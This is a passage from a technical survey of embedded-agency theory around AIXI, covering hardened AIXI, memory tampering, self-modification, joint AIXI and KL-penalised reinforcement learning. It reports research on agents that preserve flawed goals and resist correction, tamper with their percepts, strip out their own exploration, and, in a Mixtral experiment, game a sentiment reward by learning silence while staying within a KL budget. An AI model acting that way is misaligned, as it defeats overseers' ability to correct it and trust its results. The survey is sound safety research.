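The pessimistic value also has a technical advantage. If an algorithm can approximate both the probabilities and a continuous utility function from below, then an algorithm can also approximate the pessimistic value from below. The standard value under the death reading generally lacks this property when rewards can be negative. The death reading has a different benefit, which is that designers can assign a utility to histories that end. They could make death as bad as they liked instead of accepting the default of zero.

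Wyeth and Hutter call their analysis exploratory and concede that ignorance alone does not justify pessimism. They mention a third option, going back to Solomonoff, which is to ignore the stalled programs at each step and rescale the remaining predictions so that they add up to 1. An AIXI built this way would assign zero probability to its percepts ending. It could treat the anvil as bad only by predicting what the specialist described, a black screen and the lowest possible reward at every step from then on.

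## Damage, tampering and self-modification

An anvil that falls on an agent immediately stops it from making decisions. Heat, radiation, a programmer or the agent itself can also alter how it makes decisions while leaving it running. None of AIXI's hypotheses include such a change. The harm depends on whether the agent chooses the change, has no choice in it or never notices it.

### Heat, radiation and a deal between robots

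Soares describes a game in which an agent can lose its reward by computing too much. The agent faces a box of ten prizes. It can take one prize for a reward of 1, or crack the box open and take all ten for a reward of 10. Cracking the box requires reversing a hash, which takes a very large amount of computation. The box contains a thermometer and destroys every prize if the agent gets too hot, so an overheated agent earns 0 whatever it does.

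Soares calls this the Heating Up game and argues that Hutter's framework cannot express it. An environment in that framework receives only the agent's action. But two machines could give the box the same code, one after a long search that generated heat and the other because it already had the code in memory. The machine that searched earns 0 and the other earns 10, and no function of the action alone can return both results. Legg and Hutter's intelligence score therefore leaves such problems out.

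Wyeth (*Unbounded Embedded Agency*, 2025) considers this a poor example. An approximation of AIXI that controls which computations run on its hardware will learn how they affect its temperature, as it learns any other effect of its actions. If it doesn't control them, the test is rather unfair, though a learner with experience of similar situations could still predict that it was about to heat up.

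This is a good answer about learning, but it changes the agent. If designers add an output that limits the agent's computation, the game becomes an ordinary environment in which that output has consequences. AIXItl has no such output and runs a vast number of programs at every step. In a two-player version of the game, both players earn 2 if they cooperate, and both earn 1 if the opponent defects. An opponent that defects whenever it detects heat would hold AIXItl to 1 in every round, even if AIXItl predicted the heat perfectly.

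Wyeth proposes a harder version, in which heat causes the hardware to make decisions the agent did not intend. AIXI would not learn to predict these errors, because it plans its own decisions rather than predicting them. Samuel Alexander suggested a simpler case, in which a robot cleans up a nuclear disaster site and radiation in some rooms flips bits in its computer.

Suppose the robot earns 0.5 per step outside such a room. Inside, one of its five possible movements seals a leak and earns 1, and the other four earn 0. The radiation makes the robot perform one of the five at random, whatever AIXI decides. In its record, sealing the leak has always earned 1, so AIXI expects to earn 1 by going in and sealing the leak, but it actually earns 0.2 per step on average there. AIXI treats each failure as the result of a bad choice that it will not make again, so it goes back in.

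In other situations an agent must alter its own machinery to succeed. Botworld, a simulated grid published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains robots that carry their programs in registers, which other robots can read. In one Botworld game, a robot with cargo worth $1 meets another, called Omega, with cargo worth $100. The game lasts five steps, and the robot's score is the value of the cargo in its home square at the end. Omega will trade only with a robot that is bound to keep its side of the deal. Omega cannot simulate a large program, so it reads the robot's first eight registers and looks for a very simple program that drops the cargo and then waits for a turn.

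A short fixed program wins this game, but AIXItl never does, no matter how large it is or how often the game repeats, because it writes only to an output register and the same program runs at every step. One repair is to let it write to its other registers too. But after its first action the robot might no longer be running AIXItl, so the theorems about AIXItl would not apply to it. The robot would also probably ruin its own program long before it learned what Omega wanted.

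A reader suggested a neater repair. AIXItl could run on a virtual machine, and each of its actions could be a complete temporary program for the robot, followed by an instruction to reload AIXItl from a backup in the remaining registers. AIXItl could then learn the effects of these programs as it learns the effects of any action. It therefore failed in the original game because of how the designers connected it to the robot, and better predictions would not have helped. But the repaired agent still does not understand that its survival depends on the backup.

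### Hardened AIXI

The irradiated robot suffers from action corruption, in which the action the robot carries out can differ from the one the agent chose. If the agent chooses action aᵢ at step i, the function f(a′ᵢ | h′ᵢ, aᵢ) gives the probability that the robot carries out a′ᵢ, where h′ᵢ is the history of percepts and executed actions so far. When the machinery works properly, a′ᵢ equals aᵢ with probability 1.

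AIXI is defined as the policy with the highest expected reward. This definition determines what AIXI does after histories it could have produced, but not after a history that contains an action it would never have chosen. The natural way to extend the definition is to have AIXI accept the recorded history and plan from there. AIXI then does not treat the unchosen action itself as evidence about how its environment works.

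Wyeth and Hutter devised an alternative, now called hardened AIXI after the practice of hardening electronics against radiation. Their disagreement about whether AIXI would drop an anvil on itself had turned on this gap in the definition. Hardened AIXI ignores its record of actions. At every step it starts again from the beginning and works out, from the percepts alone, what AIXI would have chosen:

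a*ₜ = AIXI(a*₁e₁ a*₂e₂ … a*ₜ₋₁eₜ₋₁)

Hardened AIXI then plans from this recomputed history. The robot's history contains decisions to seal the leak that earned a reward of 1 only about a fifth of the time. Hardened AIXI attributes this low success rate to the room, so it expects a reward of 0.2 from going in and stays outside. If a fault swapped the robot's left and right movements, it would learn to choose left in order to go right.

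An equivalence theorem makes this precise. Let μ be the true environment, and define a second environment μ_f that includes the corruption:

μ_f(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) = Σ μ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a′₁…a′ₜ) · f(a′₁ | h′₁, a₁) · … · f(a′ₜ | h′ₜ, aₜ)

The sum runs over all sequences of actions that might have been carried out. To an agent in μ_f, nothing has corrupted its actions, but the controls have odd effects. The theorem states that for every sequence of percepts,

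P(e₁…eₜ ; hardened AIXI in μ, corrupted by f) = P(e₁…eₜ ; AIXI in μ_f, uncorrupted)

Since rewards are part of the percepts, the two agents also have the same expected reward.

For the proof, fix a sequence of percepts and a sequence of executed actions. Their joint probability is μ(e₁…eₜ ‖ a′₁…a′ₜ) multiplied by the probability, at each step, that a′ᵢ was executed. That probability is normally a sum over every action the agent might have chosen. Hardened AIXI's choices depend only on percepts, and it breaks ties by a fixed rule, so it can only have chosen a*ᵢ and the sum reduces to the single factor f(a′ᵢ | h′ᵢ, a*ᵢ). Summing over the executed actions then gives μ_f(e₁…eₜ ‖ a*₁…a*ₜ), by the definition of μ_f. This is also the probability on the other side of the equation, because an uncorrupted AIXI that received these percepts in μ_f would choose a*₁…a*ₜ. This argument fails for the natural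 extension of AIXI because its choices depend on the executed actions in its record.

If μ and f are both computable, so is μ_f. This makes μ_f one of AIXI's hypotheses, so the on-policy convergence theorem applies. The guarantee does not remove AIXI's own weaknesses, and hardened AIXI can still stop exploring too early or start with a dogmatic prior.

An agent that discards its record of actions loses little information if it can watch its own movements, because its percepts include what its camera shows. It can then compare what it chose with what its body did. Engineers could interfere with its circuits in small, reversible ways and expect it to infer that crushing the circuits would do permanent harm. Once the agent has learned the laws of physics, the hypothesis that they also govern the interference should take few extra bits to describe. This part of the argument is informal and assumes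 that a very good approximation of AIXI exists.

Hardened AIXI still cannot believe that a computer produces its choices. As long as the circuits work, however, it predicts the robot's movements better by assuming that its choices cause them than by assuming that the physics of the circuits determines them and its choices never matter. Its choices are hard to predict from physics, but it can compute a* exactly.

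Upgrades remain a problem. A physical machine can only approximate a*, and more computing power improves the approximation. After an upgrade, the agent might classify its earlier, cruder choices as corrupted and infer that more computing power reduces corruption. That would give it a reason to seek upgrades, but nobody has proved that it would seek them, because successive approximations may be unstable. The benefit of an upgrade is also harder to predict than the effect of damage, since an agent can't easily work out what a much more capable version of itself would achieve.

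Wyeth no longer expects the theory of AIXI to deal directly with limits on computing. An agent with unlimited computing power has no use for a calculator or a scratchpad, so its theory is little help to an agent that must decide when to use one. Hardened AIXI also seems unable to reason anthropically, that is, to draw conclusions from its own existence as an observer in a particular place. It can discover its dependence on hardware only through faults, and perhaps never merely by seeing that computers exist. Wyeth's later agent, self-reflective AIXI, predicts its own actions and so handles many kinds of corruption without this patch.

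### False memories

Hardened AIXI allows for errors in its record of actions but assumes its record of percepts is correct. A real agent stores both records in the same physical memory. *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) examines what happens when the environment can rewrite all of that memory.

An agent can sometimes prove that its memory is false. It recomputes what it would have done given the recorded observations, and if the recorded actions differ, something has altered the record. Hardened AIXI makes the same comparison but concludes that the observations are genuine and the actions went wrong. The comparison alone does not show which explanation is correct. It is also useless if the environment can change the agent's code, because the agent may have followed a different policy in the past.

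Other changes pass the test. Suppose the environment lets the agent act for 100 steps, erases the latest 50 steps from its memory, alters the last remaining observation, and repeats this forever. Every action left in memory is still one the agent would have taken after the observations before it. After 10,000 steps, the agent remembers about 5,000, and the environment has altered its memory 100 times without leaving any evidence.

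A reliable clock would expose the missing steps, but not a false history of the right length. Orseau and Ring describe an environment that first learns how a predictable agent behaves when it sees only 0s and when it sees only 1s. It can then switch the agent's memory back and forth between two complete false histories, each with the actions the agent would have taken. This works against a reinforcement learner that has stopped exploring. They argue that an agent that always seeks new knowledge is safer, because no environment can keep predicting its actions, so it can be fooled only finitely often.

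Encryption is not a general solution either, because the memory is part of the environment, and in some environments the agent cannot write an encrypted record to it.

Tampering can make a random agent do better than every deterministic one. Suppose an environment with two actions resets the agent's memory to the same state after each of the first two steps and records the action the agent takes at the second step. From then on, whenever the agent repeats that action, the environment gives a reward of 0 and restores that memory. Otherwise it gives a reward of 1. A deterministic agent always chooses from the same memory, so it repeats the action and gets no reward. An agent that tosses a coin gets an average reward of 0.5 per step. AIXI is deterministic, so it would get no reward here regardless of its computing power.

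An agent that knew its memory might be false would have to estimate how likely each environment was to have produced that memory. This estimate leads to a regress, because what happened depends on what the agent did, which depends on what it remembered at the time. Orseau and Ring avoid the regress by averaging over the action sequences the agent could have taken. They suspect that no way of assigning these probabilities is uniquely correct.

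### Agents that the world can edit or compute

Orseau and Ring had already studied changes to an agent's code. In one paper, they let the environment read the code but not change it, as Omega does in Botworld. Even then, no agent can do at least as well as every other agent in every environment, even in the long run. For any agent, some environment recognises its code and gives it a reward of 0 forever, while giving every other agent 1.

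Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) also lets the environment rewrite the agent's code. At each step the agent proposes its next program, and the environment returns the program that will actually run. A computer with unlimited power, outside the world, still executes that program.

Ring and Orseau gave an agent a device that lets it set its own inputs, so it can set its reward to 1 forever. After that, only a change to its code can lower its reward. In their simplest case, the code either stays intact or is replaced by a "simpleton" program that always receives a reward of 0. The reward is 1 exactly when the code is intact, so the best reward-seeking agent behaves like a survival agent, whose only goal is to preserve its code. Ring and Orseau argue, without a general proof, that real reward-seeking agents could come to behave this way. Like AIXI, a survival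 agent may stop exploring, for example if it comes to believe that some action makes the environment delete its code for one step.

The outside computer is still unrealistic. In their next model, Orseau and Ring, in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, removed it and made the environment compute the agent. Let πₜ be the contents of the agent's part of the world at time t, ρ a probability distribution over how the world develops, u a utility function and γₜ the weight of step t. The value of a development so far is

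V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) · [γₜ u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)]

where the sum runs over the possible values of πₜ. The best agent is the initial program π₁, of at most l bits, with the highest value V(π₁). Without the limit on length, the best program might be infinitely long. The definition needs no time limit, because the world determines how much computing the agent gets.

Unlike AIXI's formula, which takes a maximum over actions at every step, this one has no such maximum and doesn't distinguish actions from percepts. Once the world starts running, physics determines everything, including what the agent decides. Only the programmers, who are also part of the world, make a real choice, when they write the first l bits.

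Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life. With l = 10,000, the programmers can fill a square of 100 by 100 cells. The utility is 1 at each step while a pattern called the agent's "heart" survives. Gliders, which are small patterns that travel across the grid, may destroy it. Suppose that the heart in one initial square has a 1 in 100 chance of being destroyed at each step, and the heart in another has a 1 in 1,000 chance. The second heart lasts ten times as long on average, so its square scores higher under the formula, whether or not that square contains anything like a belief or a plan. The agent might drift away from its original cells, or its boundary might disappear.

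The formula also avoids the question of how an agent should reason about itself. It scores every possible program by what would happen to that program and selects the one with the best score, whether or not that program reasons about itself.

Soares objects that the definition is little help in understanding how an embedded agent should learn, because someone has to supply a ρ that already expresses our beliefs about the world. Orseau and Ring suggest a universal distribution adjusted for what people know, but concede that they "greatly lack insight into ρ". Soares's criticism seems right if the aim is to guide design. The formula specifies what programmers would want from their first l bits, but not which bits to write. It does give a precise meaning to questions that can't be expressed in AIXI's framework, such as which initial programs are likely to survive.

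### When an agent rewrites its own goals

Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that a sufficiently intelligent agent will protect its goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if its future self still pursues them. Bill Hibbard gave a formal version in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). Hibbard's agent modifies itself only if doing so strictly increases its expected value, and it never chooses to change its utility function.

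*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) points out a difficulty with that condition. An agent that has no idea what a modification would do may expect no gain from it, so under Hibbard's rule it also leaves itself alone. If it breaks ties another way, it may destroy itself. Everitt and colleagues wanted a result that holds however the agent breaks ties.

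In the paper's model, every action has two parts, one that affects the world and one that selects the agent's next policy or utility function. The agent can install almost any replacement at any time. The paper compares three ways of calculating an action's value. Below, h is the history, a is the part of the action that affects the world, and e is the next percept. The agent currently has policy π and utility function u, and the action installs π′ and u′. E is the expected value over percepts, and γ is the discount factor.

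Their example is a chess program that sends its moves through a text interface. A bug lets it enter a command that changes its utility function to "always 1". Suppose that it now wins 60 per cent of its games and values a win at 1, and that it would win only 5 per cent after the change because it would no longer care which moves it made. (The percentages are invented.)

| Type of agent | Value of an action | Expected score per game if it keeps its goal | Expected score per game if it enters the command |
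|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | E[u′(hae) + γV(hae; π)], with later steps judged by the utility function then in force | 0.6 | 1 |
| Ignorant | E[u(hae) + γV(hae; π)] | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Realistic | E[u(hae) + γV(hae; π′)] | 0.6 | 0.05 |

The hedonistic agent enters the command because it judges the future by the goal it will have then. In the worst case, its only goal afterwards is to survive so that it keeps receiving a perfect score. The ignorant agent judges the future by its present goal but assumes that its present policy will keep choosing its actions, so it expects the command to make no difference and may enter it by accident. Everitt and colleagues note that agents are typically ignorant if they are built on the assumption that actions never affect the agent itself. AIXI is built on that assumption, so it could choose an action that rewrites its code without accounting for the change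 in its policy.

The realistic agent keeps its original goal. Everitt and colleagues proved that if its first policy is optimal, every policy it later installs also acts optimally by the original utility function, in every situation the agent actually reaches. The proof goes step by step. Suppose the agent has acted optimally so far and considers installing a policy that would choose a worse action after some percept. Because the agent gives every percept a positive probability, the new policy would have a lower expected value by the original utility function than the first policy. An optimal agent therefore rejects it. The agent can still install a faster program that makes equally good choices.

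This result is stronger than Hibbard's because it covers every optimal policy. It does not prevent the chess program from tampering with its percepts, for example by altering the chessboard software to report wins. It also does not protect the agent from changes that others make.

Goal preservation can also be harmful. If the designers make a mistake in the utility function, a realistic agent will resist correction. An agent whose utility function is supposed to change as it learns what people want will prefer to modify itself so that it stops learning. A realistic agent may also remove Thompson sampling or random exploration from its own program, because they usually lower the reward it expects. The failures they were meant to fix would then return.

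The theorem also assumes that the agent knows what each modification will do. A real agent would have to work this out, perhaps for a successor more capable than itself. Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a design for a self-improving program, rewrites its code only after proving that the change will increase its expected utility. *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) adapts Orseau and Ring's model to study agents that require a proof before approving a modification. Such an agent has to reason about a successor that also relies on proofs, so it runs into limits like the one that defeats AIXItl's search for proofs. If the agent's reasoning is too powerful, the reasoning becomes inconsistent and the agent may approve obviously bad changes, but if it is too weak, the agent cannot approve even obviously good ones.

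## Predicting one's own actions together with one's observations

AIXI never learns that radiation garbles its movements, because it plans its actions rather than predicting them. One repair is to write the agent's actions and percepts as a single sequence, a₁e₁a₂e₂..., and apply ordinary Solomonoff induction to all of it. Some of the programs that print this sequence compute a world in which a fault, or an anvil, changes what the agent does, so the agent could learn about such events. Wyeth recalls convincing himself, when he first worked with Hutter, that this solved the problem. He now considers it "a worse theory of intelligence". It is unclear how such an agent should plan or whether it always learns to predict its percepts, and it may treat its own guesses as knowledge.

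### Mistaking a guess for evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes a game with two closed boxes. One contains a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. An expert knows which box contains the prize and always opens it. A predictor watches many of these games but never sees what the expert was told. It learns that the expert opens each box half of the time and that a prize always follows.

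Now the predictor has to play, without information about where the prize is. It picks a box at random and opens box 1. In every game it has observed, an expert who opened box 1 found a prize there, so it assigns probability 1 to finding one too, although the true probability is one half.

Bayes' rule shows where the false confidence comes from. Let θ be the arrangement of the boxes and a the choice of box. There are two ways to update on the choice:

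Conditioning: P(θ | a) is proportional to P(θ) · P(a | θ)

Intervening: P(θ | do(a)) = P(θ)

The factor P(a | θ) expresses how much a choice reveals about what the chooser knew. It belongs in the calculation when the expert chooses, but not when a predictor picks at random, because a random choice is not evidence about θ. The notation do(a) means that something outside the model set the action. The contents of the opened box still count as evidence in both cases.

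The right calculation depends on what causes what. If someone waited to see which box the player picked and always hid the prize there, the player would be right to expect it. A record of choices and results does not show which of these cases is true.

The mistake can grow with repetition. Ortega and colleagues consider a gambling machine with five levers. The best lever pays three times in four, and each of the others pays one time in four. The expert, who knows the best lever, pulls it with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. An agent imitates the expert without knowing which lever is best. This table shows how one pull changes the odds that the pulled lever, rather than any one of the others, is the best.

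| Result of the pull | Factor for the choice | Factor for the result | Odds if the agent conditions on its choice | Odds if it treats the choice as an intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lever pays | 6 | 3 | multiplied by 18 | multiplied by 3 |
| Lever pays nothing | 6 | 1/3 | multiplied by 2 | divided by 3 |

An agent that conditions on its own choices doubles its odds on a lever each time the lever pays nothing. In one run of 20 rounds, such an agent pulled a poor lever 19 times and won five times. Over the last five rounds of three runs, it pulled the best lever 5 times out of 15, all in the same run. An agent that treated its choices as interventions pulled the best lever 14 times out of 15. The second agent is doing Thompson sampling, which therefore follows from the correct update without being added as a separate rule.

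Language models can make the same mistake. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, imagine a model that lacks the information to identify a research paper's author and guesses "Maxwell". The guess then becomes part of the model's input. Most people who write down an author's name know it, so the model may treat its own guess as evidence that the name is right. The effect is small when the observations already reveal what the expert knew.

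AIXI avoids the mistake because its hypotheses take actions as inputs instead of predicting them. This protection disappears without a boundary between agent and world.

### Joint AIXI

Wyeth and Hutter studied the repair after Wyeth had looked for a solid formal proof that AIXI cannot work as an embedded agent and found none. Their agent, joint AIXI, applies the universal prior M to the combined sequence of actions and percepts. After a history h and an action a, it gives the percept e the probability

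M(e | ha) = M(hae) / M(ha)

It then plans as AIXI does, with these probabilities in place of AIXI's.

AIXI updates a hypothesis's weight using only the probability the hypothesis gave to each percept. Joint AIXI also uses the probability the hypothesis gave to each action, including the action the agent is now considering. Suppose two hypotheses have equal weight. Under one, a door is unlocked and the agent pushes it with probability 0.9. Under the other, the door is locked and the agent pushes it with probability 0.1. When joint AIXI considers pushing, its probability that the door is unlocked rises from 0.5 to 0.9, while AIXI's stays at 0.5.

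Joint AIXI chooses actions according to what philosophers call evidential decision theory. Causal decision theory, by contrast, counts only what an action causes. Treating the agent's choice as evidence about the lock is a mistake if nothing connects the two. But when an agent plays against a copy of itself, its choice is evidence about the copy's choice, and the embedded Bayesian agents of *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* exploit this.

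Joint AIXI need not share the gambler's delusion. The gambling agent had only one model, in which an expert made every choice. M also includes every pairing of a lower semicomputable policy with a lower semicomputable environment. If these pairs were the only hypotheses, and each pair's weight were the product of its policy's weight and its environment's weight, an action would change the agent's beliefs about its policy but not about its environment. Wyeth and Hutter show that the agent would then predict percepts using a mixture equivalent to AIXI's, up to a constant factor. An agent that keeps pushing locked doors also gathers evidence that its pushing a door gives no information about whether the door is locked.

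They also mention a compromise, a mixture that keeps all of M's hypotheses but judges each one only by its predictions of percepts. It assigns any series of percepts at least a fixed fraction of the probability that AIXI's mixture does, so it keeps AIXI's prediction guarantees while still allowing hypotheses that link actions to percepts.

### Choosing later actions or predicting them

Joint AIXI assumes that it will choose the best action at every later step. An agent that predicts its own actions could instead choose only the next one and predict the rest. Wyeth finds this more natural for an agent that is uncertain about what it will do. It also lets the agent account for faults in its future behaviour, but the agent risks expecting to behave like someone less competent.

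Douglas and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win. Starting with a heart wins half the time, whatever follows, and every other sequence loses. Among players who choose at random, those who start with a diamond win one game in four and those who start with a heart win one in two. A predictor that learns from these players will correctly assign a probability of 1/3 to a winner having started with a diamond.

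Suppose an agent chooses each move by using the predictor to predict what a winner would do next. After a diamond it always plays two more and wins, but it starts with a heart two times in three. It wins two-thirds of its games when it could win all of them. More data from the same players would not help, because the predictor already predicts them correctly.

Retraining the predictor on the agent's own games does help. In these games the agent always wins after starting with a diamond, so the odds of a diamond on the first turn double with each retraining, from 1:2 to 1:1, then 2:1 and 4:1. Douglas and colleagues proved that repeating this retraining leads to an optimal policy in the limit and removes the delusion about hidden knowledge. Small neural networks they trained on simple games improved in the same way.

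The agent can correct this error only if it sometimes starts with a diamond. An agent that always took the option with the higher predicted reward would choose a heart (1/2) over a diamond (1/4) every time, so it would never play the games that would correct its belief. This is another failure to explore, but here the untested belief is about the agent itself.

### A simple world that joint AIXI may fail to learn

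The convergence theorem would settle what joint AIXI learns if one of its hypotheses had generated its whole history, including its actions. But no lower semicomputable hypothesis is known to generate those actions, which joint AIXI chooses by maximising over M's own predictions. Wyeth and Hutter therefore consider the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions, and ask whether M still learns to predict the percepts.

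The test case uses a very simple environment. The agent chooses 0 or 1, and the percept is a copy of its choice, which also serves as the reward. A record might begin 00 11 11 00 11. Anyone who saw a page of this could easily predict every second bit, however irregular the others were.

Yet for some action sequences, M's probability for the correct copy does not converge to 1. Wyeth and Hutter took this result from *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011), which was motivated by classification. A program that learns to label images sees alternating images and labels, and it should be able to learn the labels even if no algorithm could have generated the images.

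The failure comes from programs that stall. Lattimore and colleagues first construct a string z whose two one-bit continuations have almost no weight under M. For a chosen number n, they start with the empty string and approximate M from below. Whenever the estimate for one continuation exceeds 2^(−n), they add the opposite bit to z. Each addition excludes at least 2^(−n) of the total weight, so there are at most 2^n additions. After the last one, neither continuation's weight ever exceeds 2^(−n), so their combined weight is at most 2^(1−n).

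The string z has far more weight. A program that contains n can carry out the procedure and print z bit by bit, then wait forever for a signal to add another bit. Describing n takes at most about 2 log₂ n bits, so the weight of z is at least about 1/n². For n = 20, ignoring constant factors, z has a weight of 1/400 and its continuations have a total weight of 1/524,288. After z, M therefore assigns a probability of less than 1/1000 to there being a next bit.

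Joining longer and longer strings of this kind produces an infinite sequence with infinitely many such points. Doubling every bit turns that sequence into a record of the copying environment. For every program that stalls in the original sequence, a slightly longer one stalls in the doubled sequence just before a copy is due. These programs' share of the weight does not shrink to zero, so M's probability for the correct copy is below 1 by at least some fixed amount infinitely often.

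M's probability for the correct copy always stays above some positive constant, while its probability for the wrong bit tends to zero. A forecaster who named the more likely bit would therefore eventually make no mistakes on the copies. An agent is more vulnerable because it plans with the probabilities themselves. If it treats missing probability as the probability of death, as AIXI does by default, it will keep assigning some probability to its next action killing it.

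The result also shows that the dominance property behind most of the theory's guarantees fails. Suppose the copying environment has a 20-bit description. Whatever the agent does, AIXI's mixture gives the complete record of percepts a probability of at least 2^(−20), or about one in a million. If joint AIXI's predictions fall short by a tenth at infinitely many steps, the probability it gives to the record falls below one in a million after 132 such steps and continues towards zero. So no constant factor can relate joint AIXI's predictions to AIXI's, and joint AIXI's total loss grows without bound. Wyeth and Hutter conjecture that dominance also fails in the other direction, because learning from one's own actions should sometimes improve predictions.

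In *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) use a broader definition of the universal semimeasure than Lattimore and colleagues did. They think the failure occurs for some universal semimeasures but not all.

### What rescaling the predictions repairs

Since missing probability causes the failure, a natural fix is to rescale the predictions, as Solomonoff did. Lattimore and colleagues proved that the rescaled predictor learns every computable pattern of this kind, however irregular the rest of the sequence. Suppose a program that always halts predicts some of the bits, always correctly, and declines to predict the others. The rescaled probabilities of the bits it predicts then converge to 1 as the sequence continues.

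The proof relies on wrong copies being easy to detect. An algorithm can cut off any program as soon as it prints one, so programs that print a wrong copy after a given history behave like programs that print one finite string and stop. Along any infinite sequence, the total weight of such programs shrinks to zero relative to the weight M gives to the history. Lattimore and colleagues took this last step from an unpublished result. Bauwens and Kuznetsov could not find a public version of it, but they have proved convergence by a different method for patterns that a program can check.

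For joint AIXI, this means rescaled predictions converge to the truth in every deterministic environment that keeps producing percepts, even if an adversary picks the actions. Nobody knows whether the same is true when the environment is partly random, and Wyeth and Hutter doubt it.

Even in the deterministic case, the guarantee is weaker than the one for ordinary prediction, where each extra bit in the source's description adds only about 0.69 to the bound on total error. Bauwens and Kuznetsov proved that the total error on the copied bits alone can be infinite, although it grows extremely slowly. The total squared error is finite, but their bound on it grows in proportion to k⁴ · 4^k, where k is the length in bits of the program that checks the pattern, so each extra bit more than quadruples the bound. They don't know whether a much smaller bound exists.

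An infinite total error leads to a peculiar pessimism, illustrated by the old question of whether the sun will always rise. Two people have seen it rise every morning. One of them also owns a black box that produces new information each day, with no known connection to the sun. For certain outputs of the box, its owner becomes more and more confident about the next sunrise, yet assigns zero probability to the sun rising every day forever. An agent's own actions could have the same effect as the box's outputs, making the agent certain that a reliable world will one day stop being reliable.

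These problems disappear if the predictor treats the other bits as inputs instead of predicting them. The total error on the copies is then finite. AIXI treats its actions this way, so the boundary that prevents it from modeling its own hardware also gives it a stronger learning guarantee.

It is unknown whether joint AIXI would ever choose one of the bad sequences. An agent with a computable policy would avoid them with probability 1, even if it tossed coins to choose its actions, because the ordinary convergence theorem would apply to its whole record. In the copying environment, a bad sequence would require joint AIXI to keep mixing in 0s in a pattern that no algorithm can produce, even though choosing 1 always earns the full reward and an endless series of 1s is easy to predict. This makes the failure seem unlikely in this environment but doesn't prove that it can't happen, and we can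 infer little from it about environments where the best actions are complicated.

### Keeping an agent close to a predictor of trusted people

A model that predicts actions can also be used to restrain an agent. Designers who don't fully trust a reward function can train a predictor on the behaviour of people they do trust, then limit how far a reward-seeking agent may depart from it. AI companies have used this method to turn language models into assistants. The usual measure of departure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the agent's policy π from the predictor β, which is the average of ln(π/β) over what the agent does. If an agent always follows a course of action that the predictor gave a probability of 1 in 22,000, its divergence is ln 22,000, or about 10 nats.

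*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) gives a formula for the best policy under a penalty of this kind. In the basic case, the policy multiplies the predictor's probability for each text by e raised to the power of the text's reward, then rescales the results to sum to 1. The predictor serves as the prior and the reward as evidence. A text with a prior probability of zero stays at zero, but raising a text's reward by 10 multiplies its odds by about 22,000.

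The restraint therefore works only to the extent that the predictor rules out bad behaviour. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue that a good Bayesian predictor rules out very little. Suppose the trusted people never take a certain action and the predictor gives it a probability of 0.5 per cent. This is an excellent prediction, since the people's divergence from the predictor is only 0.005 nats. An agent that takes the action 0.5 per cent of the time matches the predictor exactly, but its divergence from the people is infinite.

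Their main theorem concerns a predictor ξ that uses Solomonoff induction. Let U be the agent's utility function, let E be an event that has never happened before, and let v be any value below the highest expected utility available. If E happens after a history x, there is a policy with an expected utility above v whose divergence from the predictor, over the rest of the agent's life, is at most

d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v · ξ(x)) bits,

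where d is a small constant and ξ(x) is the probability that the predictor gave to the history. If these terms add up to 30 bits, a budget of about 21 nats is enough for the agent to pursue nearly the highest possible reward.

The proof resembles the construction of a dogmatic prior. Every hypothesis about how the trusted people behave has a twin that makes the same predictions until E happens and then predicts the actions of a reward maximiser. The twin's program is longer only by the number of bits in the bound. Since E has never happened, both hypotheses fit the data equally well. If the bound is 30 bits, the predictor therefore gives at least about a billionth of its weight to hypotheses in which the people start maximising U once E happens, whatever they are really like. That is a negligible error for a predictor, but the agent can choose to act on those hypotheses.

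More training data hardly helps, because it affects the bound only as simple events gradually stop being new. Cohen and colleagues proved that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Even reaching a time step whose number has a short description counts as such an event. The agent can imitate the predictor exactly until one occurs, and then use all of its allowed divergence from the predictor.

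The theorem implies that the agent will do something terrible only if we also assume that policies with nearly maximal reward are bad because the reward function leaves out something important.

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an open language model. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation. An unmodified copy of Mixtral played the student and also served as the predictor. Another program scored how positive each of the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. The agent had a fixed budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation, which lasted 256 tokens (words or parts of words).

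With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply earned 0.5 because it counted as neutral. The agent used much of its budget at the start to establish the silence. After that, the predictor assigned high probability to more silence, so continuing used almost none of the budget. The agent also switched from double to single spacing so that more empty replies would fit. With 10 nats, it did the same less consistently.

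When another language model, GPT-3.5, compared pairs of conversations, it preferred the unmodified teacher's to the 20-nat agent's 89 per cent of the time, and to the 10-nat agent's 85 per cent of the time. Cohen and colleagues consider it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the agent stayed within 10 nats of the predictor but departed by more than 10 nats from the people whose writing the predictor had learned from.

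When they made the conversations longer without raising the budget, empty replies became more frequent with a budget of 20 nats and stayed about as frequent with 10. The behaviour did not become more normal, even though the average divergence per token fell. A low average is therefore little reassurance, because a single high-divergence change of course can determine everything after it.

The experiment supports the claim that an agent can easily redirect a predictor towards simple behaviour that people would not show. The theorem also relies on reward-maximising behaviour being simple in general, which the experiment does not test because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to this reward. The damage in the experiment was also mild.

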